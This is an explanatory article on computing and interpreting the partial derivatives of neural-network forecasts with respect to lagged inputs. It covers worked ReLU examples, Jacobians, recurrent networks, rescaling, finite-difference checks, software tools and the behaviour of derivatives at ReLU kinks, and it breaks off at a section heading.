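# Using partial derivatives to explain deep neural network forecasts

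## What a partial derivative says about a forecast

A forecasting network is a computer model that takes past values of one or more series, such as monthly inflation or the temperature at a weather station, and predicts a later value. Such networks often forecast well, but a trained one may hold thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular forecast came out high or low. Economists, weather scientists and machine-learning researchers all use partial derivatives, under different names, to explain what drives a forecast. The partial derivative of a forecast with respect to one input is the rate at which the forecast would change if that input moved slightly while every other input stayed the same. These derivatives are fairly easy to compute, but it is harder to know what they are evidence for, because the slope of a model, the slope of the real relationship behind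 the data and the effect of a cause can be three different numbers.

### From regression to a network

The coefficients in a linear regression are partial derivatives. Suppose an analyst forecasts next month's inflation as 0.1 + 0.5·x1 + 0.2·x2, where x1 is the latest value and x2 the one before. Past values used as predictors are called *lagged inputs*. The partial derivative with respect to x1 is its coefficient, 0.5. It is the same in a boom or a slump and for any value of x2, so one number per input is enough to describe how the forecast responds to that input.

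A feed-forward neural network replaces the single weighted sum with layers of them. "Feed-forward" means that information passes in one direction, from the inputs through one or more *hidden layers* to the output. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022), which presents software for computing these derivatives, describes how each unit in a layer works. The unit multiplies every incoming value by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an *activation function* to the total. If every unit passed its total along unchanged, the network would reduce to a regression, a single weighted sum of the inputs with the same slopes everywhere. A popular activation function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

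Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting with Deep Pooled Panel Neural Networks*, use ReLU in the hidden layers and a linear output, so the forecast is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. They note that this makes the final layer much like an ordinary regression on transformed inputs. Training searches for weights that make the average squared forecast error small on past data. The weights then stay fixed, so the *sensitivity* of the forecast to an input, meaning its partial derivative at one input point, reflects only a change in that input.

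The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a forecast looks. A *direct* forecast comes from a model trained for that horizon, which predicts the chosen date in one pass. An *iterated* forecast runs a one-step model repeatedly, feeding each prediction back in as an input. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) explain in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* that iterated forecasts are in theory more efficient if the one-step model is correctly specified, while direct forecasts are more robust if it is not. On 170 monthly US macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2002, they found that iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, and did relatively better as the horizon grew. Their models were linear, though, and Chronopoulos and colleagues chose direct forecasts for their networks. With direct forecasts, the seven-day and fourteen-day networks are separate models, so a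 difference between their slopes may reflect a real delay in the response or merely the separate training.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Working networks are too big to differentiate on paper. The one that Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained to forecast a system of just three variables has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units, which comes to about 13,000 weights and biases. Two hidden units are enough to see how slopes behave. Let x1 be the latest value of a series and x2 the one before, both measured as deviations from the average, and let

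forecast = 0.6·ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2) − 0.9·ReLU(x1 − 1).

The first term carries recent values forward. The second lowers the forecast, but only when the latest value is above 1.

At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.4, the total inside the first ReLU is 1.0. The total inside the second is −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero. The forecast is 0.60. Small changes in x1 and x2 affect the forecast only through the first term, with slopes of 0.6 for x1 and 0.3 for x2.

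If the latest value is instead 1.2 and x2 is still 0.4, the totals are 1.4 and 0.2, and the forecast is 0.84 − 0.18 = 0.66. Because x1 now affects both terms, its slope is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, while the slope for x2 is still 0.3. The forecast is higher than it was when the latest value was 0.8, but a further small rise in that value would lower it.

| x1 | x2 | Forecast | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
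|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.66 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The top two rows have the same x1, but the higher x2 in one of them pushes the first unit's total above zero, which raises the slope for x1 from 0 to 0.6. No single coefficient could therefore summarise this model. Because the inputs change from month to month, each slope applies to a particular month. Chronopoulos and colleagues therefore plot their derivatives as lines over time, though these lines can also move because the researchers re-estimate the network as new data arrive.

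For small changes in the inputs, the change in the forecast is approximately the sum of each input's slope at the starting point times its change. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) bases its method on this rule, the first-order Taylor expansion. If x1 rises by 0.05 and x2 falls by 0.1 from (0.8, 0.4), the rule gives a change of 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0, and the forecast stays at 0.60. In a ReLU network the rule is exact until a unit switches on or off. At the switching point, x1 = 1 in this example, the slope jumps and the ordinary derivative does not exist.

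Slopes also have units, so comparing them can mislead. In *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, Errico (1997) computed the sensitivities of a 24-hour forecast of a rapidly deepening cyclone. Changing the temperature by one kelvin at the point where the forecast was most sensitive to it would alter the predicted spin of the air about nine times as much as changing the northward wind by one metre per second at its own most sensitive point. That factor would be different if the wind were measured in kilometres per hour, which is why Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs first. Even then, an input with a large slope is not necessarily important. Errico observed that if meteorologists already know the initial temperature somewhere very accurately, they don't need to take more measurements there, however sensitive the forecast is to it.

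A sensitivity is different from an input's share of the forecast. Dividing a forecast into contributions from its inputs, relative to a reference input called a *baseline*, is *attribution*, which Higgs and colleagues treat as a separate family of methods. The simplest version multiplies each input by its slope, with zero as the baseline. At (0.8, 0.4), this assigns 0.48 to x1 and 0.12 to x2, which add up to the forecast of 0.60. At (0.8, 0), it assigns nothing to x2, although the slope for x2 is still 0.3. Both results are correct, because the earlier value adds nothing to the forecast at that point but the forecast would still respond if that value changed.

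### Three readings of the same number

Suppose the two-lag network forecasts inflation, and an analyst reports the slope of −0.3 on the latest value. The analyst may be describing the trained network, how inflation actually behaves, or what would happen if somebody pushed inflation up. Each successive claim needs all the evidence required for the previous one, plus more.

Anyone with the trained network's weights can confirm by arithmetic that the partial derivative is −0.3. No fact about inflation could overturn this, because it is a claim about the network. A derivative computed from a network trained on random noise would describe that network just as accurately. The claim is modest but useful, for instance to someone who wants to know whether a forecasting system reacts absurdly to its inputs.

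The *true slope* is the derivative of the real relationship between the inputs and the expected outcome, which the network only estimates. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), an early paper on explaining classifiers (models that assign labels), defines one explanation as the gradient (the list of partial derivatives) of the true class probability and another as the gradient of the learned model's probability. It acknowledges that nobody has access to the true distribution in practice. It also shows how a learned slope can be wrong. When a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is trained on two clusters of points along a line, its output drifts back towards zero beyond the clusters, so the derivative there points the wrong way.

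A network that forecasts accurately can still have inaccurate derivatives. Chronopoulos and colleagues appeal to the universal approximation theorems, by which a large enough network can come within any chosen distance of a continuous function. The theorems guarantee only that the values are close, and two curves with close values can have quite different slopes. Higgs and colleagues could check for this problem directly because they could calculate the true derivatives from the known equations of their three-variable system. Their network accounted for 99.99% of the variance in held-out data, but its sensitivities could depart most from the true ones in the regions where it forecast best.

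A *causal effect* is the change in the outcome that would follow if someone set an input to a different value. If −0.3 were a causal effect, raising the latest value from 1.20 to 1.25 and changing nothing else would lower next month's value by 0.015 on average. Knowing the true slope would not establish this, because the data show what tends to follow when an input happens to have some value, and inputs often change for reasons that also change the outcome. For example, a falling barometer often comes before a storm. A network might perfectly capture the relationship between the reading and later rainfall, including its slope, but forcing the needle down would not cause rain.

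This difficulty is acute in pandemic data, because governments tighten restrictions in response to rising infections. Chronopoulos and colleagues use lagged policy measures to lessen it. They also describe their model as reduced-form, meaning it summarises patterns in the data without specifying the mechanism, and contrast it with epidemiological models that rely on strong assumptions to make causal inference possible. Yet they label their plots of derivatives as "the effects of policy". This is an easy mistake to make, because econometricians commonly use "effect" for slopes of every kind.

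### Where the method comes from

In econometrics, partial derivatives are often called *marginal effects*. Chronopoulos and colleagues describe their use as common practice, from the simple regression model to impulse responses, which trace how a shock today spreads through later periods. Meteorologists use derivatives to find which features of today's atmosphere matter for tomorrow's storm. Their older method was to change the initial conditions, rerun the forecast and compare the results, but Errico pointed out that this shows the effect of one specific change and little about any other. An *adjoint model* instead works backwards from a chosen forecast quantity to compute its derivatives with respect to all the initial values in a single run. In 1997, Errico reported that the use of adjoint models had grown rapidly over the previous decade.

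For neural networks, Pizarroso and colleagues trace the partial-derivatives method to papers of the 1990s, including one by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek in 1995. Some researchers of that period used it to find inputs that could be removed from a small network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They too started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. For a nonlinear model, they replaced the weight with the derivative at the given image and called the result a *saliency map*. The map shows the size of each derivative but not its sign. That may be enough to locate a dog in a photograph, but a forecaster usually wants to know the direction of a response as well as its strength. Higgs and colleagues note that saliency with the sign kept is the machine-learning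 counterpart of the meteorologists' adjoint sensitivity, and software for training networks can compute it by the same kind of backward pass.

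## Computing the derivative for each lag

A backward pass starts from a single number, but forecasting networks usually produce several, so the analyst must first choose which number to explain. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, examined an El Niño network that takes twelve months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields and predicts an index of Pacific sea temperature for each of the next 24 months. They differentiated the index for one target month at a time. In a separate experiment on a simulated fluid heated from below, they differentiated the average temperature inside a small region 20 steps ahead, which is also a single number. Differentiating the sum of the forecasts for all horizons gives the sum of their slopes, so a past value that raises next month's forecast and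 lowers next year's may seem to have no influence.

If the network forecasts a range, the analyst also has to choose whether to differentiate the median or the bounds. If one extra unit in the latest value raises the upper bound by 0.5 and the lower bound by 0.2, the interval widens by 0.3, which the slope of the median would not show. The `explain` function in neuralforecast, a forecasting library from the company Nixtla, covers the median by default and the two bounds on request. For models that forecast by averaging random simulations, the analyst should hold the random draws fixed, or the slope will change from one run to the next.

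The network also has to be in evaluation mode, because two common training techniques would otherwise distort the derivatives, even with the weights fixed. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, so every run would give different slopes. Batch normalisation rescales each unit using the mean and spread of the examples processed together, so the forecast for one date would depend partly on the other dates in the batch. Evaluation mode turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use stored averages. PyTorch, the software framework used for many of these networks, uses this mode in its tutorial on explaining predictions.

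Computing the derivatives can cause an error in recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time. The FAQ for Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, lists this error as "cudnn RNN backward can only be called in training mode". It comes from cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural-network routines. The analyst can disable cuDNN for the calculation, or put only the recurrent layer in training mode after setting its dropout to zero.

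### From the output back to the lags

The chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive steps. In a feed-forward network there are only two kinds of step. When a unit's input passes along a connection, the slope is the weight of that connection. When a unit applies its activation function, the slope is that of the function at the unit's current total. Pizarroso and colleagues arrange these slopes in matrices, one pair per hidden layer, and multiply them together. With K hidden layers, and reading from the output back to the inputs, the result is

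J = W_out · D_K · W_K · … · D_1 · W_1.

J is the *Jacobian*, the table of each output's sensitivity to each input, with one row per output and one column per lagged input. W_k holds the weights leading into hidden layer k, and W_out holds those leading into the output. D_k is a diagonal matrix, with the activation slopes of the units in layer k on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The biases do not appear because they are constants. The weights are the same for every date, so any difference between the sensitivities in March and June must come from the D matrices. With ReLU units, the diagonal entries are ones and zeros (when a unit's total input is exactly zero, the software assigns the slope).

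In the two-lag network from the previous section, W_1 has the rows (1, 0.5) and (1, 0), and W_out is (0.6, −0.9). At the point (0.8, 0.4) the first unit is on and the second is off, so the diagonal of D_1 is (1, 0). Multiplying W_out by D_1 gives (0.6, 0), and multiplying that by W_1 gives (0.6, 0.3), whose entries are the two slopes found earlier by hand. At (1.2, 0.4) both units are on, and the same multiplication gives (−0.3, 0.3).

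In pseudocode, the calculation for a single chosen output is:

```
put the network in evaluation mode
run it forward on the past values x, storing each layer's totals z[k]
g = weights from the last hidden layer to the chosen output
for k = last hidden layer down to first:
    g = g * activation_slope(z[k])     # unit by unit
    g = g · W[k]                       # back through the weights
return g                               # one slope per lag
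```

At every stage, g contains the rate at which the forecast responds to each unit. The final multiplication converts these into rates for all the inputs at once, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every lag. A pass in the forward direction would follow one lag and give its slope for every output. Which direction needs fewer passes therefore depends on the number of lags and outputs. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LagNet*, study networks that take 96 past values and predict up to 720 steps ahead. One backward pass gives the 96 slopes for one horizon, but computing the slopes for all 720 horizons takes 720 backward passes or 96 forward ones.

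For a single forecast with many inputs, working backward takes far less computation. Chen and colleagues' El Niño network has about 2.3 million input values, judging by the grid they describe, and they obtained the slopes of one month's index in one backward pass. Changing the inputs one by one would have required at least one extra forecast for each.

In practice, nobody has to write out these matrices, because *automatic differentiation* software records each operation in the forward run and applies the chain rule to the record. The derivatives are exact apart from rounding, and the method handles convolutions and attention as easily as simple layers. Xiao, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks*, use it to insert neural networks into a Chinese global weather model. They point out that the traditional alternative, deriving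 the equations by hand for each network, is slow and error-prone. Their tool works in both directions. The forward version, which meteorologists call a tangent linear model, multiplies the Jacobian by a chosen change in the inputs. The reverse version, the adjoint, differentiates a single number, a weighted sum of the outputs.

### Iterated forecasts and recurrent networks

A direct forecast needs only this calculation. An iterated forecast needs more care, because a past value can affect a later forecast both directly and through earlier forecasts. If f(x1, x2) is the two-lag network, its two-step forecast is f(f(x1, x2), x1). The one-step forecast replaces the latest value, and x1 becomes the value before it.

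At (0.8, 0.4) the one-step forecast is 0.60, so the second run has inputs 0.60 and 0.8. The totals inside its two units are 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0 and 0.60 − 1 = −0.4. Only the first unit is on, and the slopes of the second run are again 0.6 for its newer input and 0.3 for its older one. The slopes of the two-step forecast follow from adding up the routes:

- The latest value, x1, acts through the one-step forecast (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) and also directly as the older input of the second run (0.3). Its slope is 0.66.
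- The value before it, x2, has dropped out of the window and acts only through the one-step forecast. Its slope is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The routes can also have effects of opposite sign. At (1.2, 0.4) the one-step slope for x1 is −0.3, but the two-step slope is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.3 = 0.12. A small rise in the latest value would lower the forecast for next month and raise the one for the month after.

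Code that produces iterated forecasts often breaks this calculation. If the program converts the first forecast to an ordinary number before feeding it back, automatic differentiation treats it as a constant. At (0.8, 0.4), the software would then report slopes of 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.66 and 0.18, with no error message. To avoid this, the analyst must keep the whole loop inside the calculation the software records. Chen and colleagues did this for four networks that each predict one step of the heated fluid's motion, passing the derivative back through 20 successive predictions. The same pass also gave them the slopes with respect to the intermediate states.

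A direct two-step network is a separate model, so its slopes need not equal 0.66 and 0.18. The iterated slopes also depend on how the one-step network behaves when its own predictions are used as inputs. If one of those predictions falls in a range where the network had little training data, the later slopes are less reliable.

Recurrent networks have a similar structure inside a single forecast. At each step the network updates a set of internal numbers, its state, from the previous state and the new observation. Suppose that U holds the weights from the old state to the new one, W the weights from the observation, V the weights from the state to the forecast, and D_s the activation slopes at time s. For a forecast made at time t, the slope on the observation j steps earlier is

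V · (D_t U) · (D_(t−1) U) · … · (D_(t−j+1) U) · D_(t−j) W.

In *Analytical Calculation of Partial Derivatives in RNN*, Ortiz González derives this kind of product for a network with one recurrent layer, working back through time first and then through the layers. Each additional step into the past adds another factor of D·U. The matrix multiplication sums the contributions of all routes through the units of the state without listing them individually.

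The effect of all these factors is easiest to see without activation functions. In a linear state-space model, which updates its state with the same matrix at every step, the derivative with respect to an earlier input is a power of that matrix times the matrix through which inputs enter (*WaveSSM*, 2026). If the state is a single number and the multiplier is 0.9, the derivative for an input twelve steps older is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 times as large. With a multiplier of 0.5, it is about 0.0002 times as large. Repeated multiplication alone can therefore make a network like this almost insensitive to last year's values.

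### How architecture shapes the lag profile

A lag profile plots slope against the age of the input. Part of its shape comes from the type of network rather than from how long past values affect the series.

*U-Former ODE* (Kuleshov, Marusov and Zaytsev, 2026) compares four trained models by the average size of the gradient at each input position. The paper then fits a straight line to the logarithm of that size against position and calculates R², the share of variation the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means the average size shrinks or grows exponentially with position. The main forecasting experiments used 720 past observations to predict the next 720.

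| Model | How it processes the past | R² | Lag profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | Recurrent network | 1 | Fades exponentially with age |
| PatchTST | Transformer, which compares blocks of past values directly | 0.12 | Roughly even |
| Neural CDE | Differential equation driven by the series | 0.51 | Larger for older values |
| U-Former ODE | Short differential equations combined with a Transformer | 0 | No trend with age |

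DeepAR's gradients at the early positions were so small that the computer stored them as exactly zero. The Neural CDE result surprised Kuleshov and colleagues, who explain it with an earlier theorem that the upper limit on an observation's influence grows exponentially with the time left until the end of the window. That fits the pattern, but the actual influence of older observations could still be far below this limit.

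R² is a crude summary of a lag profile. It measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, and a network with an uneven profile, such as one with sharp peaks at daily intervals, could score near zero. An even profile also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. On ETTm1, a standard set of electricity-transformer readings, Neural CDE had an error score of 0.261, compared with 0.439 for PatchTST and 0.584 for DeepAR.

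*Forking-Sequences* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the architecture is responsible. It reports gradients for small networks with synthetic random targets. These targets contained no real memory, yet the gradients still faded exponentially with input age in an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer, but not in a Transformer. The paper also found that training the LSTM on forecasts from every date in the window, instead of only the last, kept the gradients for old inputs large. However, these are gradients of the training loss rather than of a forecast. Old inputs affect that loss directly through the forecasts made at early dates, so their large gradients do not show that the final forecast depends on the distant past.

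The slopes also reflect the data. Yu and colleagues drew the full table of slopes, with a row for each horizon and a column for each position in the window. In a plain linear model, a simple feed-forward network, PatchTST and TimeMixer, the large values tended to lie along diagonals. Each diagonal joins the pairs of horizon and position that are the same distance apart in time. In hourly data, for example, the value one day before the target hour sits at a different position for each horizon but always on the same diagonal. None of these four models had a built-in rule to produce this pattern.

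Yu and colleagues then imposed this diagonal pattern on DLinear, a linear forecaster, by giving all the weights on a diagonal one shared value, adjustable only by a factor for each horizon and each position. This cut the average number of parameters from 65,200 to 2,400. The squared error fell by 1.3% on average across the ETT datasets and rose by 0.9% to 2.2% on four others. Since accuracy changed little, the diagonals probably capture most of what those linear models had learned about timing. The pictures are less useful for comparing how strongly models respond, because each picture has its own colour scale.

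### Converting to original units

Analysts usually rescale the data before training, so the derivative refers to the rescaled variables. If they standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, they can convert the derivative to the original units by multiplying it by the output's standard deviation and dividing by the input's. Suppose a network predicts electricity demand from yesterday's temperature, and the derivative between the standardised variables is 0.4. If demand has a standard deviation of 500 megawatts and temperature has one of 8 degrees, the derivative in the original units is 0.4 × 500 / 8 = 25 megawatts per degree.

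Min-max scaling maps each variable's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1, so the range replaces the standard deviation in the formula. If demand varies over 3,000 megawatts and temperature over 40 degrees, the same response of 25 megawatts per degree would appear in the rescaled network as 25 × 40 / 3,000, or about 0.33. The two scaled slopes, 0.4 and 0.33, describe the same response. When a model forecasts a series from its own past values and the analyst scales inputs and output the same way, the two factors cancel and the slope needs no conversion.

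The number of conversion factors to track grows quickly with the number of variables. Xiao and colleagues normalise eleven inputs separately at each of 89 atmospheric levels, which makes 979 combinations of input and level. They put the normalisation and its reversal inside the network so that the surrounding weather model can exchange physical quantities with it. Automatic differentiation then includes the conversion factors without further work.

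Per-window normalisation is harder to undo. Many recent forecasters subtract the mean of the current input window, divide by its standard deviation, run the network, and then reverse both operations on the forecast. The mean and standard deviation depend on the lagged inputs, so they have slopes of their own. Let L be the number of values in the window, u_j the normalised value at lag j, g the network's normalised forecast and g_j its slope with respect to u_j. In original units, the slope for lag j is

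g_j + (1 − Σg_i)/L + u_j · (g − Σg_i u_i)/L.

Treating the window's mean and standard deviation as constants leaves only g_j. The second term is the response through the mean, and the third is the response through the standard deviation.

Suppose a network takes a window of four values and its normalised forecast is half the latest normalised value. The normalised slopes are then 0.5 for the latest value and zero for the other three. In the original units, however, the forecast is half the latest value plus half the window's average, so the slopes are 0.625 for the latest value and 0.125 for each of the others.

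These four slopes add up to 1 because of the normalisation. If every value in the window rises by one unit, the mean rises by one and the normalised values stay the same, so the forecast also rises by one. The slopes of any network with this kind of normalisation therefore sum to 1, whatever the data. For a series that returns halfway to a fixed average each month, the true slopes would sum to 0.5. The preprocessing would cause the difference, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a finding about the persistence of the series.

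### Checking against finite differences

A wrong conversion or a broken loop produces plausible numbers, so the result is worth checking by changing an input. The usual check computes one forecast with a lagged input raised by a small step δ and another with it lowered by δ, then divides the difference between the two forecasts by 2δ. The check should start from the raw data so that the changed value passes through every stage, including the normalisation.

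If the step δ is too large, the function's curvature distorts the estimate by an amount roughly proportional to δ². A very small step makes the two forecasts nearly equal, so rounding causes a large error in the estimate, proportional to the computer's relative precision divided by δ. For a smooth function, the best step is roughly the cube root of that precision times the typical size of the input. That cube root is about 0.000006 in double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits, and about 0.005 in single precision, which stores about seven and is the usual choice for neural networks.

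ReLU networks need a different choice of step size. They are linear between kinks, so the formula is exact unless the step crosses one. In the example network at (0.8, 0.4), changing x1 by 0.1 in each direction gives the correct slope of 0.6. Changing it by 0.3 takes the upper value past the kink at x1 = 1 and gives 0.45. A large network has many kinks close together, so it is sensible to run the check in double precision with a series of steps, each a tenth of the one before. The results should agree over some range of step sizes. If they don't, the point may lie on or very near a kink.

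The analyst can test all the lags at once by changing them together in a random direction and comparing the resulting change in the forecast with the sum of each slope times the change in its lag. A mistake in any slope will almost certainly show up after two or three random directions.

Chen and colleagues made a tougher comparison with larger, physically meaningful changes. They altered sea temperatures and winds along patterns observed before El Niño events, and the network's response closely matched the prediction from its slopes. Such agreement confirms only that the slopes describe the network's behavior. In the heated-fluid experiment, the slopes of all four networks also predicted the networks' responses well, but three of the networks had slopes far from those of the governing equations.

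### Current software

In R, the NeuralSens package by Pizarroso and colleagues calculates the derivatives of feed-forward networks from several common packages, including the `forecast` package's `nnetar`, which uses lagged inputs. For other feed-forward networks, the user can supply the weights, layer sizes and activation functions directly. Ortiz González's RNN_XAI extends this approach to recurrent networks and reports a derivative for every input at every time step. In weather forecasting, TorchNWP, by Xiao and colleagues, lets models written in Fortran call a PyTorch network and its derivatives.

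PyTorch users can compute the gradient directly or with Captum. Captum's `Saliency` method returns absolute values by default, so a forecaster who wants to know whether increasing a past value raises or lowers the forecast needs to set `abs=False`.

The explanation feature in Nixtla's neuralforecast, still in beta, is more convenient, but its five methods all produce attributions rather than slopes. The default, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero baseline to the actual input, and does not work for models in the library's recurrent mode. Another method multiplies each input by its slope, as described in the previous section. If the user has the library rescale each whole series before training, the scores are in scaled units and no longer add up to the forecast, so Nixtla recommends scaling by window when additivity matters. To get a sensitivity in original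 units, it is more reliable to differentiate the complete calculation in PyTorch, from raw past values to final forecast.

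## ReLU, SGD and Adam: derivatives where the function has a kink

A ReLU network may have no derivative at a kink, where the total input to some unit is exactly zero, but automatic differentiation still returns a number there. Researchers have studied this problem mostly for its effect on training, which uses derivatives with respect to the weights rather than the derivatives with respect to the inputs that explain a forecast.

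### Two derivatives of the same network

To train a network, the software differentiates the loss (here, the average squared forecast error) with respect to the weights and biases, holding the data fixed. A sensitivity is instead a derivative with respect to an input. The analyst computes it after training, when no optimiser is running.

The simplest optimiser is *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD. At each step, the software picks a small batch of training examples, computes the gradient g of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights and biases θ a short distance in the opposite direction:

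θ ← θ − α · g

The learning rate α controls the size of the step. Chronopoulos and colleagues used *Adam* (adaptive moment estimation), a variant of SGD, with batches of 14 observations. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Both start at zero, and step t is:

```
m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
θ ← θ − α · [m / (1 − β1^t)] / (sqrt[v / (1 − β2^t)] + ε)
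```

Common values for β1 and β2 are 0.9 and 0.999. Dividing by 1 − β1^t and 1 − β2^t corrects for starting the averages at zero, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. On the first step the corrected averages equal g and g², so a weight moves by about α whether its gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. With SGD, the larger gradient would move the weight a million times as far as the smaller one.

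The choice between SGD and Adam affects an explanation only through the trained weights, because neither update rule appears in the calculation of a sensitivity. The two optimisers usually arrive at different weights, but if they arrived at the same ones, every sensitivity would also be the same.

### The usual defence

Chronopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU has no derivative at zero and give the usual reasons for not worrying about it. Gradient descent works well enough in practice that one can treat the function as differentiable. Following the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, they also argue that rounding errors make it very unlikely that the software will ever evaluate the gradient exactly at zero. Even if it did, they write, SGD and Adam would use "the right sub-gradient at zero".

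The differentiation software sets ReLU's derivative at zero before SGD or Adam receives the gradient, so the optimiser doesn't choose it. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021), although the right-hand derivative is 1. There may be no single correct value to use.

The two-lag network from the earlier sections shows why. Its forecast is 0.6·ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2) − 0.9·ReLU(x1 − 1), and its second unit switches on at x1 = 1. Let s be the value that the software assigns to ReLU'(0). At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.4, the reported slope for x1 is 0.6 − 0.9s. With s = 0 this is 0.6, the correct slope for a small decrease in x1, and with s = 1 it is −0.3, the correct slope for a small increase.

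Where the derivative does not exist, mathematicians use a *generalised derivative*, which for one variable can be any value between the slopes on the two sides, here the interval [−0.3, 0.6]. For several inputs, Clarke's standard definition takes the gradients at nearby points where they exist, finds their limits as the points approach the kink, and includes everything between those limits. At (1, 0.4) this gives all the pairs from (0.6, 0.3) to (−0.3, 0.3), so the slope for x2 is 0.3 whatever slope the software uses at the kink.

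The more familiar "subgradient" comes from the theory of convex functions, where it means the slope of a line that touches the function and never rises above it. No such line exists at x1 = 1, because the forecast has a peak there. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that non-convex functions may have no subgradient and points to Clarke's definition instead.

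Part of the finite-difference check from the previous section can also miss an exact kink. Raising and lowering x1 by the same small step gives 0.15, the average of the two slopes, for every step size up to a fairly large one. These estimates agree with each other but not with the software's 0.6. Computing the slopes for the upward and downward changes separately gives −0.3 and 0.6, which reveals the kink.

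### When the reported slope is wrong

A more serious failure is possible when two kinks coincide. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, including at zero. But if the software uses s as the derivative of ReLU at zero, the chain rule gives s + s = 2s there. The standard choice of s = 0 therefore produces a slope of 0, and s = 1 would produce 2. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, credit the example to a 2018 paper by Kakade and Lee.

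The two units don't have to cancel exactly. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example 2·ReLU(x) − ⅓·ReLU(−x), whose slope is ⅓ below zero and 2 above it. Any generalised derivative at zero must lie between those values, yet backpropagation returns 0. An analyst would conclude that the input doesn't matter, even though increasing it raises the output on both sides of the kink.

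The reported slope at zero can also depend on how a programmer writes the formula. ReLU(−x) + x is the same function as ReLU(x), but the reported slope is 1 for the first version and 0 for the second. *Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic Differentiation* (Baumgärtner and Bethke, 2024) lists the slope that several tools assign to |x| at zero, which is 0 in PyTorch and TensorFlow and 1 in JAX. Coding ReLU as (x + |x|)/2 would therefore give a slope of ½ in PyTorch and 1 in JAX, though the built-in ReLU gives 0 in both.

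Bolte and Pauwels proved the broadest of several results about when automatic differentiation is correct. They showed that it returns the true gradient *almost everywhere*, whatever the value of ReLU'(0). The exceptions have zero volume, like a line on a plane. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is consistent with this, since automatic differentiation gets its derivative wrong only at x = 0.

Lee and colleagues object that a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and a finite set also has zero volume. So in principle, every number the computer can represent might be an exception. They construct a program for which this is true, which computes x plus a constant, but for which the software returns whatever slope the designer chose in advance at every representable number. Nobody would write such a program by accident, so the question is what can be guaranteed for ordinary networks.

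If every unit in a ReLU network has its own bias, automatic differentiation provably gives the exact derivative with respect to the weights and biases wherever one exists. At a kink it gives a generalised derivative, as long as the software sets ReLU'(0) to 0 or 1. The proof uses the fact that changing a unit's bias moves its total input off zero without changing the totals of other units in its layer. If a unit is at its kink and the network's output is still differentiable, the output can't depend on that unit, so the chain rule multiplies the arbitrary value of ReLU'(0) by zero. The theorem usually doesn't cover convolutional layers, because many of their totals share one bias.

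Baumgärtner and Bethke use a condition called the linear independence kink qualification. It holds if, among the units whose totals are exactly zero, no total has a gradient that is zero or a weighted sum of the others' gradients. Any value of ReLU'(0) from 0 to 1 then gives a generalised derivative. The condition fails for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, because the totals x and −x have slopes of 1 and −1, and one slope is the negative of the other. With a single input, it fails whenever two units are at their kinks together.

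Biases ensure that the condition holds for training on one example at a time, because each bias moves its own total independently. Baumgärtner and Bethke extend the result to batches, provided the software uses the same value of ReLU'(0) for every example, as standard tools do.

These guarantees for training don't apply to explanations. Consider ReLU(x + b1) − ReLU(−x + b2), with both biases equal to zero. At x = 0, the function has a kink when b1 or b2 changes alone, and the software's answer of 0 is a legitimate generalised derivative. But an analyst explaining a forecast holds the biases fixed and changes x. The function then equals x and has a slope of 1, but the software still returns 0.

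For input derivatives, the analyst has to apply the linear independence condition to the inputs. The two-lag network meets the condition at (1, 0.4), where only one unit is at its kink and that unit's total responds to x1. A network with many lags and one unit at zero by chance will nearly always meet it too. The reported slopes are then valid for at least some directions or a mixture of them, though the analyst may still need to know which. The main risk is that many units reach zero at the same input.

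### How often exact zeros occur

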